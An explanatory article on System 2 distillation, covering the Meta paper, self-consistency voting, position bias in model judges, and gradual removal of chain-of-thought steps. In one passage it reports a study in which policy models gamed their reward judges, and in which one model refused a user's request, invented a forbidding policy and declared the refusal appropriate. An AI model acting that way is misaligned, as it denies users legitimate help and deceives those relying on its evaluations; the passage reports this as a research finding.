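# Distilling System 2 into System 1: training language models to answer without explicit reasoning

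## How System 2 distillation works

System 2 distillation trains a language model to give directly the answers it would otherwise reach by writing out intermediate text. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu, Jing Xu, Jason Weston and Ilia Kulikov of Meta's research laboratory FAIR ran Llama-2-70B-chat, Meta's 2023 open-weight chat model, with four slow prompting methods, then trained it on the final answers alone. With three of the methods, the trained model kept all or nearly all of the gain in accuracy while using a fraction of the computation. With the fourth, chain-of-thought on grade-school mathematics, training did not improve accuracy. The first version of the paper was posted on 8 July 2024 and the third on 24 July. The NeurIPS 2024 workshop System-2 Reasoning at Scale accepted it as a poster.

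The terms System 1 and System 2 come from psychology. In the account Daniel Kahneman popularized, System 1 is quick and automatic, while System 2 is slow and takes effort. Practice can move a skill from System 2 to System 1, which psychologists call automaticity. For example, a driver plans the first trip to a new job turn by turn, but some months later drives there with hardly a thought.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Yu and colleagues define System 1 as producing the response directly from the input, with no intermediate tokens. They define System 2 as any procedure that generates intermediate tokens before the final response, whether in one prompt or several. A System 1 answer still takes plenty of computation, since the input passes through many layers of the network and each layer produces vectors that the next one uses,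 but the model doesn't output these vectors as text.

### Four ways of writing before answering

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a model to write out its steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model gives 27 when it answers immediately. When it writes out the steps, it subtracts 20 from 23, adds 6 and gets 9. The prompt in the 2024 experiments tells the model to "give step by step reasoning before you answer" and to put its result after the words "Final answer", so that a program can separate the answer from the reasoning.

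The written steps seem to matter. Wei and colleagues tried having models print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or write the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no reasoning.

Rephrase and Respond (RaR) has the model reword a question before answering it. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argued that models often fail because they read a question differently from the person who wrote it. For example, GPT-4 could go wrong when asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month (it was August), and in its explanations it sometimes treated "even month" as a month with an even number of days. In the two-step version, one call to the model rewords and expands the question and a second call answers it.

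One task in the 2024 experiments was to join the last letters of the words in "Edgar Bob", which gives "rb". The first prompt asks the model to rephrase the question and "separate these 2 words in the revised question". The second prompt contains only the reworded question, whereas Deng and colleagues had also included the original. The request to separate the words is a hint from someone who knew what makes the task difficult, so the prompt contains some human knowledge of the task even though no human supplies any answers.

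System 2 Attention (S2A) also rewrites the input, but to remove text that could pull the model towards a wrong answer, such as a user's suggestion. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, asked Llama-2-70B-chat which American actor also plays in the band Dogstar, adding that the user thought it was Johnny Depp but wasn't sure. The model agreed and made up a career for Depp as the band's guitarist. Under S2A, a first call extracts "the part that is unbiased and not their opinion" and sets out the question separately. A second call, instructed to be unbiased, answers from the rewritten text, and here the model correctly named Keanu Reeves. The second call doesn't receive the original input, so any useful information the rewrite omits is lost.

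Branch-Solve-Merge (BSM) is the most elaborate of the four. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for tasks with several requirements at once, such as judging which of two chatbot replies is better. Given the branch prompt, the model lists up to five criteria suited to the user's question. The solve prompt is then run once per criterion, and the model scores each reply from 1 to 5 on that criterion alone. The merge step combines the scores into a verdict.

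In one example from the 2024 paper, a user complains of watery coffee. Reply A suggests more grounds, a different grind and filtered water; reply B asks how the user made the coffee. The model chose relevance, accuracy, clarity, helpfulness and personalization as its criteria, gave A four points on every one and B two points on most, and picked A as the winner. In their main text, Yu and colleagues describe the merge as an average of the scores, but the prompt they print has the model write a summary and then pick a winner. Saha and colleagues had built both kinds of merge, one that added up the scores and one that let the model decide.

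The intermediate text serves different purposes in these procedures. RaR and S2A use it to improve the question, which the model then answers more or less as usual. In a chain of thought, the text holds partial results, and each step depends on the one before it. Leaving the text out may therefore hurt performance much more in some cases than in others.

### One model as teacher and student

Distillation usually trains a small student model to imitate the outputs of a separate, larger teacher, so that users get much of the teacher's quality while running a smaller model. In System 2 distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. It uses the slow procedure to write the training answers, then learns to produce those answers without the procedure.

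Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) had already used a similar idea in *Learning by Distilling Context*. They had a model work through eight-digit additions on a scratch-pad, then trained the same model to predict the final sum without one. They explain that ordinary distillation relies on the teacher and student having different parameters. In their method, the two start with identical parameters, and the learning comes from differences in their inputs and in what they have to predict. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines "context distillation" in the same terms, with one model in both roles. Yu and colleagues added a range of more elaborate prompting procedures and a way of sorting the answers before training on them.

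Their method runs as follows, with p standing for the language model and S_II for the System 2 procedure.

1. Collect inputs x without answers. These are easy to come by: one public collection holds a million real conversations between people and a chatbot.
2. Run the procedure on each input: S_II(x; p) → z, y. Here z is all the intermediate text and y is the final answer.
3. Throw z away.
4. Filter the answers, keeping those that pass a test of consistency.
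5. Fine-tune p on the remaining pairs (x, y), computing the loss on the tokens of y only.

In the last step, the model reads x and assigns a probability to each token of y in turn, and training adjusts its parameters to make those tokens more likely. The training data doesn't include the reasoning z, so the model has to learn its own way of computing y from x within its layers. No person or stronger model supplies correct answers, so any improvement can come only from the model's own System 2 answers and how the filter selects among them.

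The fine-tuned model answers directly, meaning without a separate reasoning stage, though its reply can be longer than a word. After training, replies averaged 4 tokens when the model judged between two chatbot answers, about 25 on the last-letter task and 56 on trivia questions. When asked who Christopher Robin's father was, with a hint that it might be Roald Dahl, the model wrote a paragraph about A.A. Milne and Dahl before distillation and a single sentence naming Milne afterward. Distilled replies to yes-or-no questions about coin flips averaged 50 tokens, which leaves room for a sentence or two of reasoning inside the answer. The definition allows this because the procedure determines which text counts as intermediate (z) and which counts as the answer (y).

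### Filtering by agreement

Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so they used agreement between answers as a sign of quality. Their simplest filter runs the procedure several times on the same input (eight for RaR, ten for chain-of-thought) and keeps the most common answer. If no answer wins, they discard the example. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of voting, called self-consistency, as a way to answer questions without any training. They reasoned that different lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

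Counting votes works only when a program can tell that two answers are the same, and full-sentence answers to trivia questions rarely match word for word. For S2A, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore used universal self-consistency (USC), in which the model reads the sampled answers and finds the consensus. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) asked the model to select the most consistent response. Yu and colleagues instead gave the model twenty answers and asked it to write a new one in line with the majority.

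Twenty answers is a lot for USC to compare. Chen and colleagues found that USC nearly matched exact vote-counting on GSM8K with eight samples, but that its accuracy fell with sixteen. They suspected that the model handled long prompts poorly and counted imperfectly. In the 2024 experiments, twenty answers sometimes did not fit into Llama 2's context window. The researchers then cut the set to ten, or picked one answer at random if ten were still too long. USC as they used it replaces answers instead of dropping examples, so it works more as a way of writing better targets than as a filter.

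For BSM, the researchers changed the input in a way that should not affect the verdict. They had the model judge each pair of replies twice, swapping the order the second time, and dropped the pair if the winner changed. A judge that always prefers the first reply would pick a different winner after every swap, so this test removes the effects of position well. It does not remove a bias toward longer replies, another known fault of language models as judges, because swapping the order doesn't change which reply is longer.

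That weakness is general, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model gives more often. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its samples are independent. The chance that at least five out of nine samples are right is about 73%, so voting helps. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

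Discarding ties doesn't change this. With eight samples and a 60% chance of being right on each, about 23% of votes end four to four. Once those are dropped, 77% of the remaining labels are correct, but if the chance of being right is 40%, 77% of them are wrong.

Voting is more likely to pick the right answer when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer doesn't need half the votes, only more than each wrong answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, the probability that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 1 if the model produces the right answer more often, and 0 if it produces it less often.

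Models favour wrong answers more often on harder questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

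A stricter threshold may help, since *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that majority answers are often wrong when few samples agree. But it would not have fixed the labels for Bahuguna's questions, where even the better model's highest-agreement answers were right only 52.5% of the time.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the parameters the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. However, the share of problems that the model got wrong more often than right shrank by a factor of 2.7. If the prompting procedures of 2024 behave like Qwen3's trained reasoning mode, which is a guess, a System 2 teacher's majority answer is wrong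 less often, but its errors are harder to detect from disagreement among the sampled answers.

A model can still improve when some of its labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning with its own majority votes as the reward. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a mathematics test. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The improvement came from training on other problems. System 2 distillation could benefit in the same way if most of its labels are right and the task has a rule that carries over from one example to the next. However, there is less chance to correct wrong labels during training, because the vote takes place once, before training starts.

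## Fine-tuning experiments on the tasks that distilled well

Yu and colleagues chose Llama-2-70B-chat because it was capable enough to gain from slow prompting and they could train it using its open weights. On each task, they compared the original model answering directly, the same model running the slow procedure (the teacher), and the fine-tuned model answering directly (the student).

| Task and procedure | Training inputs before filtering | Direct | Teacher | Student | Tokens written: direct / teacher / student |
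|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters (RaR) | 200 | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 27 / 42 / 26 |
| Coin flips (RaR) | 20,000 | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 62 / 112 / 50 |
| Trivia with a user's opinion (S2A) | 6,668 | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 165 / 147 / 56 |
| Judging replies, OASST2 (BSM) | 19,672 | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 4 / 2,118 / 4 |
| Judging replies, MT-bench (BSM) | same training | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 4 / 2,063 / 4 |

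The scores in the first three rows are accuracy, and those in the judging rows are agreement with human votes. The teacher for both RaR tasks used the two-step version. With the one-step version, in which the model rewords the question and then answers it in response to a single prompt, accuracy was only 39.5% on last letters and 58.5% on coin flips, and the model generated more tokens.

### Last letters and coin flips

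For the last-letter task, Yu and colleagues picked 1,200 English words at random and built 200 questions each for training, validation and testing. Training took three parameter updates of about 66,000 tokens each, so the model probably saw each short training question several times. Three updates is still very little training for a rise in accuracy from 30% to 98%.

Two further runs help explain the rise. The student reached 87.5% when the researchers skipped the majority vote and trained it on unfiltered RaR answers. It reached 69.5% when they applied the vote to the model's own direct answers, with no rephrasing. With 200 test questions, the standard error of these scores (roughly how far they would move with a different sample of questions) is between 1 and 3 points, so chance can't explain the differences. More than half of the 68-point gain therefore didn't require a System 2 procedure.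 The model must already have been able to pick out last letters often enough for the right answer to win many of the votes.

The coin-flip questions describe a coin that starts heads up and some people who each flip it or don't, then ask whether it is still heads up. After 100 training steps, the student scored 75.7% on about 1,330 test questions, which is within the margin of error of the teacher's 77.2%. Training on the model's own direct answers didn't help here. Accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 56.1% before training and 50% for guessing.

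The two tasks differ in how many wrong answers are possible, which may explain why the same control worked on one and failed on the other. A last-letter answer can be any of 676 two-letter strings, so wrong answers can differ from each other, but a yes-or-no coin-flip question has only one wrong answer. The model was only 56% accurate on coin flips, so the majority vote was probably wrong on many questions.

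The untrained model's accuracy depended heavily on the question's wording. Adding "Flip means reverse" to the question raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 66.8%, half the gain from two-step RaR. Adding "Answer the Yes or No question" after that lowered it to 52.9%. The student scored 75.7%, 78.9% and 74.5% with the same three wordings, so distillation also removed most of the need to find a good prompt.

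### Trivia with a user's opinion

The S2A experiment used questions from SycophancyEval, which tests how readily models agree with a user's beliefs. On the 350 test questions where the user offered an opinion about the answer, direct answers were right 51.6% of the time, S2A answers 76.0%, and the student's answers 81.3%, averaged over three random seeds. The student also wrote about a third as much as the original model, which tended to give long answers when a question contained an opinion.

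Yu and colleagues stress the importance of universal self-consistency, the step in which the model writes one answer in line with the majority of twenty. Without it, the student scored 78.6% on the same questions, 2.7 points lower. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that the step helps. The student's 5.3-point lead over its teacher is more convincing but not conclusive.

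The other 50 test questions contained no opinion. The original model scored 73.8% on them, S2A 69.3% and the student 78.6%. With only 50 questions, the standard error is around 6 points, which is larger than most of the differences between these scores. S2A's rewriting may lose useful information that the student keeps by reading the original question, but these scores are too imprecise to establish that. The results also don't separate users who guessed right from users who guessed wrong. A student could do well on mistaken opinions by learning to distrust every guess rather than to weigh each one.

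### Judging two replies

Language models that compare two replies often prefer the one in a particular position, whatever its quality. Researchers measure this position bias by showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the model's choice changes. When Llama-2-70B-chat answered directly, its choice changed on 56.7% of pairs from OASST2, a collection of conversations with human ratings, and on 80.9% of pairs from MT-bench, a benchmark covering eight domains from writing to coding.

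BSM lowered those rates to 30.4% and 21.1%, and the student lowered them further, to 12.2% and 9.1%. However, the swap test that filtered the training pairs selected for consistency, so the student should be more consistent than its teacher even if its judgement is no better.

Agreement with people also rose, from 49.1% for the teacher to 58.4% for the student on OASST2, and from 64.5% to 72.4% on MT-bench. This is a more independent check than consistency because no human votes were used in training, but the two measures are still related. A verdict that flips when the replies are swapped can match a person's preference in only one of the two orders, so a judge that is usually right will agree with people more often once it stops flipping.

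The student also outperformed GPT-4-0125-preview, a much stronger OpenAI model from early 2024, on OASST2. The student agreed with people 58.4% of the time, compared with 44.7% for GPT-4 when it answered directly and 48.7% with chain-of-thought. However, the student had trained on other pairs from the same collection. MT-bench is the fairer test because its questions come from elsewhere. On it, the student agreed with people 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.1% for GPT-4 without reasoning and 73.8% with it.

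Yu and colleagues also trained a version of the judge to write out BSM's scores and summary before the verdict. The version trained on the verdict alone agreed with people more often in seven of the eight MT-bench categories, though by only 0.01 points in one of them. The largest gap was in mathematics, 77.0% against 67.8%. A control trained on the model's own direct verdicts did worse than the verdict-only version in every category, with 54.7% in mathematics. Training on BSM's verdicts therefore helped the judge, but writing out the evaluation at test time did not.

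The drop from about 2,100 tokens to 4 overstates the reduction in computation, because it counts only the tokens a model writes. Every judge also has to read the question and both replies. BSM rereads much of that material for each criterion, so the student reads less too, but its total computation falls by less than a factor of 500.

### How a student can beat its teacher

The distilled model did better than its teacher despite being trained only on the teacher's answers, partly because voting made the training labels better than the answers used to score the teacher. A closer comparison would have been with the teacher's last-letter accuracy using a vote among eight runs, but Yu and colleagues don't report it.

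Filtering can't fully explain the gain, because the student trained on unfiltered last-letter answers still beat the teacher by 43 points. If those labels were about as accurate as the teacher was on the test, more than half of them were wrong. A student can learn from such labels when the errors have no common pattern. One simple rule fits all the correct labels, but the student would have to memorize each wrong label separately, which is hard to do in three updates. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the expected answer format, since exact-match scoring marks a right answer in the wrong format as incorrect.

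When the teacher's errors do share a pattern, the student is likely to learn them. This would explain why the coin-flip student matched its teacher but didn't beat it. It also suggests that the swap test was a better filter for judges than more voting would have been, because swapping the replies exposes at least one kind of error that repeated sampling leaves in place. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a jury of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, was right 48.2% of the time on LLMBar, a test for model judges, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. The votes tended to share errors.

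### Clarifying the question or calculating the answer

One interpretation of these results is that RaR, S2A and BSM mostly correct the model's understanding of a question, rather than supply a long calculation it couldn't otherwise perform. If so, the student only has to learn what the question asks for and what to ignore, and a small amount of fine-tuning may be enough. Yu and colleagues did not test this, though they remarked that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning from their other tasks.

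The last-letter results best fit the idea that distillation draws on abilities the model already has. Three updates are unlikely to have built a new ability, and the 69.5% control shows that the model's own direct answers contained much of what it needed. The effect of adding "Flip means reverse" also supports this idea, since flipping a coin usually means tossing it in everyday English, and the added sentence rules out that meaning. S2A fits almost by definition, because its first step only removes text.

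BSM is a less obvious case because it breaks a judgement into parts. But the model scores each criterion without seeing the other scores, so no long chain of steps builds up before the merge. The criteria may matter mainly as a list of what the judge should look for. BSM's branch prompt contains the user's question but neither reply, so the order of the replies can't affect which criteria the model picks.

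Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found some support for this in newer models. They suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers. When they had a judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair, its rate of order-dependent verdicts fell by 16.1%. The improvement is modest, so unstable standards account for only some of the inconsistency.

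The coin-flip results fit this interpretation less well. Even with the meaning of "flip" explained, the student got about a fifth of the questions wrong. It may have learned errors from its teacher's labels, or it may have had trouble keeping track of the coin, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Longer tasks, with ten words instead of two or a dozen people handling the coin, would test the interpretation directly. If it is right, distillation should work less well as the number of dependent steps grows.

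### When newer judges benefit from reasoning

Llama-2-70B-chat was such an unreliable judge without reasoning that almost any procedure could have improved it. Stronger models since then have shown less position bias, but they still have some. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared eight judges on LLMBar and found flip rates of 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for MiniMax models.

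The rate of order-dependent verdicts also depends on how close the replies are in quality. Feng and colleagues gave thirteen models 650 questions with six answers each. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave order-dependent verdicts on 7.2% of pairs. When all six came from one model, its rate was 25.0% and GPT-5-Chat's was 43.6%. People were inconsistent on 33.2% of pairs in a sample of these harder comparisons, but different people judged the two orders, so that figure includes ordinary disagreement between them.

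Fine-tuning usually makes judges more consistent. Five of the six fine-tuned judges that Feng and colleagues tested were more consistent than the models they started from. For example, the inconsistency rate of a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.3% to 44.0%. The exception was a 3-billion-parameter judge that became less consistent, and Feng and colleagues attribute this to biases in its training data.

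Several newer models can answer with or without a reasoning stage, so researchers can measure what reasoning adds while keeping the parameters the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two replies. The table shows accuracy without reasoning and then with it.

| Model size | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
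|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0% | 44.5 → 46.6% | 47.8 → 48.1% | 51.5 → 70.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0% | 46.6 → 60.1% | 71.6 → 71.7% | 65.8 → 86.9% |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1% | 60.1 → 78.8% | 84.2 → 87.7% | 77.1 → 96.1% |

Averaged over the four categories, reasoning added about 10 points at every model size, but the trend with size differed by category. On easy chat comparisons, the benefit nearly disappeared as the models grew, because the larger ones did well without reasoning. On hard chat comparisons, it grew from 2 points to 19, perhaps because the smallest model couldn't reason well enough to benefit. On reasoning tasks, it stayed near 20 points. With reasoning, the largest model also gave the same verdict more often when the order of the responses was swapped (91.3% of the time, up from 83.4%).

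On safety, by contrast, giving the 4-billion-parameter model a written list of criteria, with reasoning switched off, raised its accuracy to 95.3%, well above the 87.7% it reached by reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgements depend on applying a specific policy, which the criteria set out. BSM's branch step provides similar help, which a model might learn to do without.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models on three sets of judging tasks. Reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model. The gap shrank between the first two sizes and then widened slightly. These differences may understate the value of intermediate text, because even in non-reasoning mode the models were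 prompted to give a short explanation before the verdict, which already counts as System 2 under Yu and colleagues' definition.

In that study, reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. In one example, two solutions differed over how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The non-reasoning judge preferred the more detailed solution, which was wrong. The reasoning judge calculated the count as 7 plus 1 and chose correctly. On knowledge and safety questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes hurt, as when bringing in side issues led a judge to abandon the right verdict on a medical question. Neither study tested whether System 2 distillation follows the same pattern, but if it does, a distilled judge should lose the least accuracy on comparisons where reasoning adds little.

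Estimates of how much computation reasoning adds depend on what is counted. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens and found that reasoning used 19 times as many for the smallest model and about 6 times as many for the other two. Jayarao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and found an increase of 1.3 to 4.3 times. Much of the difference probably comes from reading the question and the replies, which takes the same computation with or without reasoning.

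A developer can use reasoning only where it helps, instead of training the model to do without it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to select which comparisons the judge should reason about. On data similar to the network's training set, the combined system matched or beat a judge that always reasoned, while using about half the compute. Letting the judge decide for itself didn't work, because the Qwen3 models answered yes more than 99% of the time when asked whether a comparison needed reasoning.

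*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later parallel to the BSM experiment. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to score about 164,000 examples with a high level of reasoning. It then trained Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores directly, and others to reason first. The teacher was a separate, larger model, so this was ordinary distillation, but the direct judges learned from final labels alone, as the BSM student did. Before training, the reasoning judges generally agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the direct ones did, but the gap was much smaller after training.

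Liu and colleagues used both kinds of judge to train other models. When they trained a model by reinforcement learning against a direct judge, its scores from that judge kept rising while its scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, because it had learned to exploit the direct judge's mistakes. Models trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but partly by deceiving it. One learned to refuse the user's request, invent a policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate.

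Yu and colleagues tested their distilled judge only on fixed sets of replies, none of which came from a model trained to score well with it. Its 72.4% agreement on MT-bench is good evidence that it can rank ordinary chatbot replies with little compute, but gives little reason to trust it as a reward for training.

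## Why chain-of-thought mathematics did not distill

Yu and colleagues also tried to distill chain-of-thought on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They got 7,461 question-answer pairs by voting over ten written-out solutions to each training question. After 5,000 updates on those pairs, the student model answered 7.13% of the test questions correctly.

| Method | One answer | Vote among ten | Tokens per answer |
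|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, eight examples in the prompt | 7.58% | 10.31% | 57 |
| Chain-of-thought, no examples | 52.77% | 59.44% | 270 |
| Chain-of-thought, eight examples | 36.39% | 63.84% | 297 |
| Student | 7.13% | 7.35% | 18 |

The test set has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of a score near 7% is about 0.7 points. The student was not measurably better or worse than the untrained model answering directly. However, the untrained model had eight solved examples in its prompt and the student had none. Yu and colleagues don't report the untrained model's direct score without examples, so training may have taught the student something small, such as the answer format. Voting barely changed the student's score, which suggests the student gave much the same answer each time.

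### Wrong labels, too little data or a missing calculation

Only 56.81% of the training labels were correct. The vote was meant to remove unreliable questions, but it removed only 12 if Yu and colleagues started with all 7,473 training questions listed on the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Grade School Math 8K*. Ten sampled answers almost always include a most common one, even if only three of them agree, so about 3,200 wrong labels stayed in the training data.

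Wrong labels can't easily explain the student's score of 7%, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have scored above 50%. The student trained on last-letter concatenation did well even though its labels were probably mostly wrong.

However, that student had little chance to memorize errors in only three updates. The mathematics student processed roughly 165 million tokens of training text, so it probably saw each question a hundred times or more. It could have memorized the answers, right and wrong, without learning to calculate any of them.

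Too little data is another possible cause. One rule answers every last-letter question, but word problems need different operations in different orders, and a final answer such as 42 gives little information about which operations produced it.

The third possibility is that a network trained on answers alone doesn't learn the right calculation, even with plenty of correct labels. Training Llama 2 on the correct GSM8K answers would have helped distinguish these explanations. Yu and colleagues had those answers, since they used them to measure label accuracy, but they don't report such a run.

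### Removing the written steps gradually

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Yuntian Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained models to answer without written steps by removing the steps a few at a time. (Yihe Deng, who led the work on RaR, is a different researcher.) The model first learns to write the whole chain and then the answer. Training then continues on shorter and shorter chains until only the answer remains.

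Their example is 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, for a total of 408. They write every number backwards, ones digit first, because that makes the digits easier to predict. The model reads "2 1 × 4 3" and trains on these targets:

| Stage | Steps to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
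| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

If training has removed the first s of the chain's m tokens, z₁ to z_m, the loss is −log P(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x). System 2 distillation starts with s = m, so its loss is just −log P(y | x). With gradual removal, the model already produces most of the calculation at each stage and has to learn to do only a little more of it within its layers.

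With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. When trained on answers alone, it scored 0% on nine-digit numbers and 29% on four-digit numbers.

The training is fragile. On seven-digit multiplication, it worked when Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data but failed when they removed sixteen. Removing tokens from the end of the chain also worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. They suspect this is because the later steps depend on the earlier ones, and a model that must internalize the later steps first has only a few token positions in which to compute them.

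The method was also tested on GSM8K, with the training set enlarged to about 378,000 examples. Mistral 7B and Phi-3 are small open-weight models from Mistral and Microsoft.

| Model | Answers only | Gradual removal | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The first column suggests that the number of training examples and the quality of their labels mattered in the Meta experiment. GPT-2 Small has about 1/600 as many parameters as Llama-2-70B-chat, yet after training on answers alone it scored almost twice as high as Meta's student. It was trained on about fifty times as many examples, probably with cleaner answers, and this comparison can't separate the effects of those two advantages.

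The second column shows the effect of the steps, because the questions and answers are the same. For Mistral, gradual removal recovered 13 of the 30 points between answers only and written steps. For Phi-3, it recovered only 3 of 46, even though that model was the best of the four at solving problems with written steps. Evidently, a model that can write out a calculation can't always learn to do it without writing the steps.

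The models and data differ from Meta's, so the comparison is only suggestive. The chains were also much shorter, with a median of about 20 tokens, whereas Llama 2's replies averaged 270. All three causes probably contributed, but the missing calculation is the one that more data didn't remove.

### Why answers alone fail to teach multiplication

Multiplication is simple enough that researchers can study what a model fails to learn from answers alone. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers. Trained on answers alone, it got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the products. A twelve-layer network trained the same way got about 1% of the products right. When the written reasoning steps were gradually removed during training, the two-layer network reached 100%.

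Each digit of a product depends on digits from both numbers. In 12 × 34, the ones digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit comes from 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4. At each place, the network needs the sum of that place's products plus the carry. With four-digit numbers, the middle places combine the most products.

The network trained by gradual removal handles this in two steps. In the first layer, attention, which moves information between token positions, picks out one digit from each number, and the network stores information about their product in the vector at the current position. When the network produces an answer digit, attention in the second layer retrieves the products required for that digit from earlier positions. Bai and colleagues could also read the running sum from this network's internal vectors far more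 accurately than from those of the network trained on answers.

The answers-only network quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, then the third, but it never learned the four in between. Its error on those digits stopped falling, although a network of the same size can represent the full solution.

Bai and colleagues then also trained the network to predict the running sum from its internal vectors at each answer digit. With this extra signal, the two-layer network reached 99% without ever seeing a written chain, so the obstacle had been learning the task rather than a lack of capacity. But the signal still supplied intermediate results, and someone had to know which ones to supply. That is easy for multiplication, where every problem follows the same procedure, but much harder for word problems.

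Training on answers can work better under other conditions. Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy on four-digit multiplication, and Deng and colleagues note that the model was trained on a mix of shorter and longer problems. The shorter problems may provide some of the help that written steps give.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied gradual removal on simple state machines. Most were counters that add each input to a running total and wrap around at a fixed limit, like a clock. The coin-flip task is a counter with two states. The networks read 15 to 25 inputs and had to give the final state. The researchers ran each configuration with 30 random seeds and counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%.

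Networks failed when trained on final states alone but succeeded when trained with every intermediate state written out. Gradually removing the intermediate states often worked too, sometimes with a single layer, so the networks can't have been using one layer per step. For a fixed number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones, and 25-layer networks did poorly. Tsilivis and colleagues take this as evidence that networks learn to compute the steps in parallel within layers.

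Counters with a prime number of states (11 or 13) were harder to internalize than counters with 14, 15 or 16 states. A network can count to 15 by keeping separate counts to 3 and 5, and Tsilivis and colleagues prove that such splitting allows a narrower network. Their construction doesn't fully explain the pattern, however, because 16 can't be split this way.

Success on familiar inputs often didn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. When Tsilivis and colleagues changed how they sampled the inputs, so that their totals were skewed, networks that wrote out the states did about as well as before. Networks trained by gradually removing the steps succeeded much less often, and in the two runs plotted in detail, accuracy on these inputs fell as more steps were removed.

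They also prove that gradually removing written steps can teach a task that is very hard to learn from answers alone. The input is a string of bits, and the answer says whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. A guess that omits one hidden position is right only half the time, so the model gets no sign that it is close. Written steps solve this by giving the result after one hidden position, then two, and so on. The theorem shows that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn these steps and then learn to answer every input correctly as the steps are removed, all within a reasonable amount of training time. The odd-or-even rule is built into the network, so it only has to learn which positions matter.

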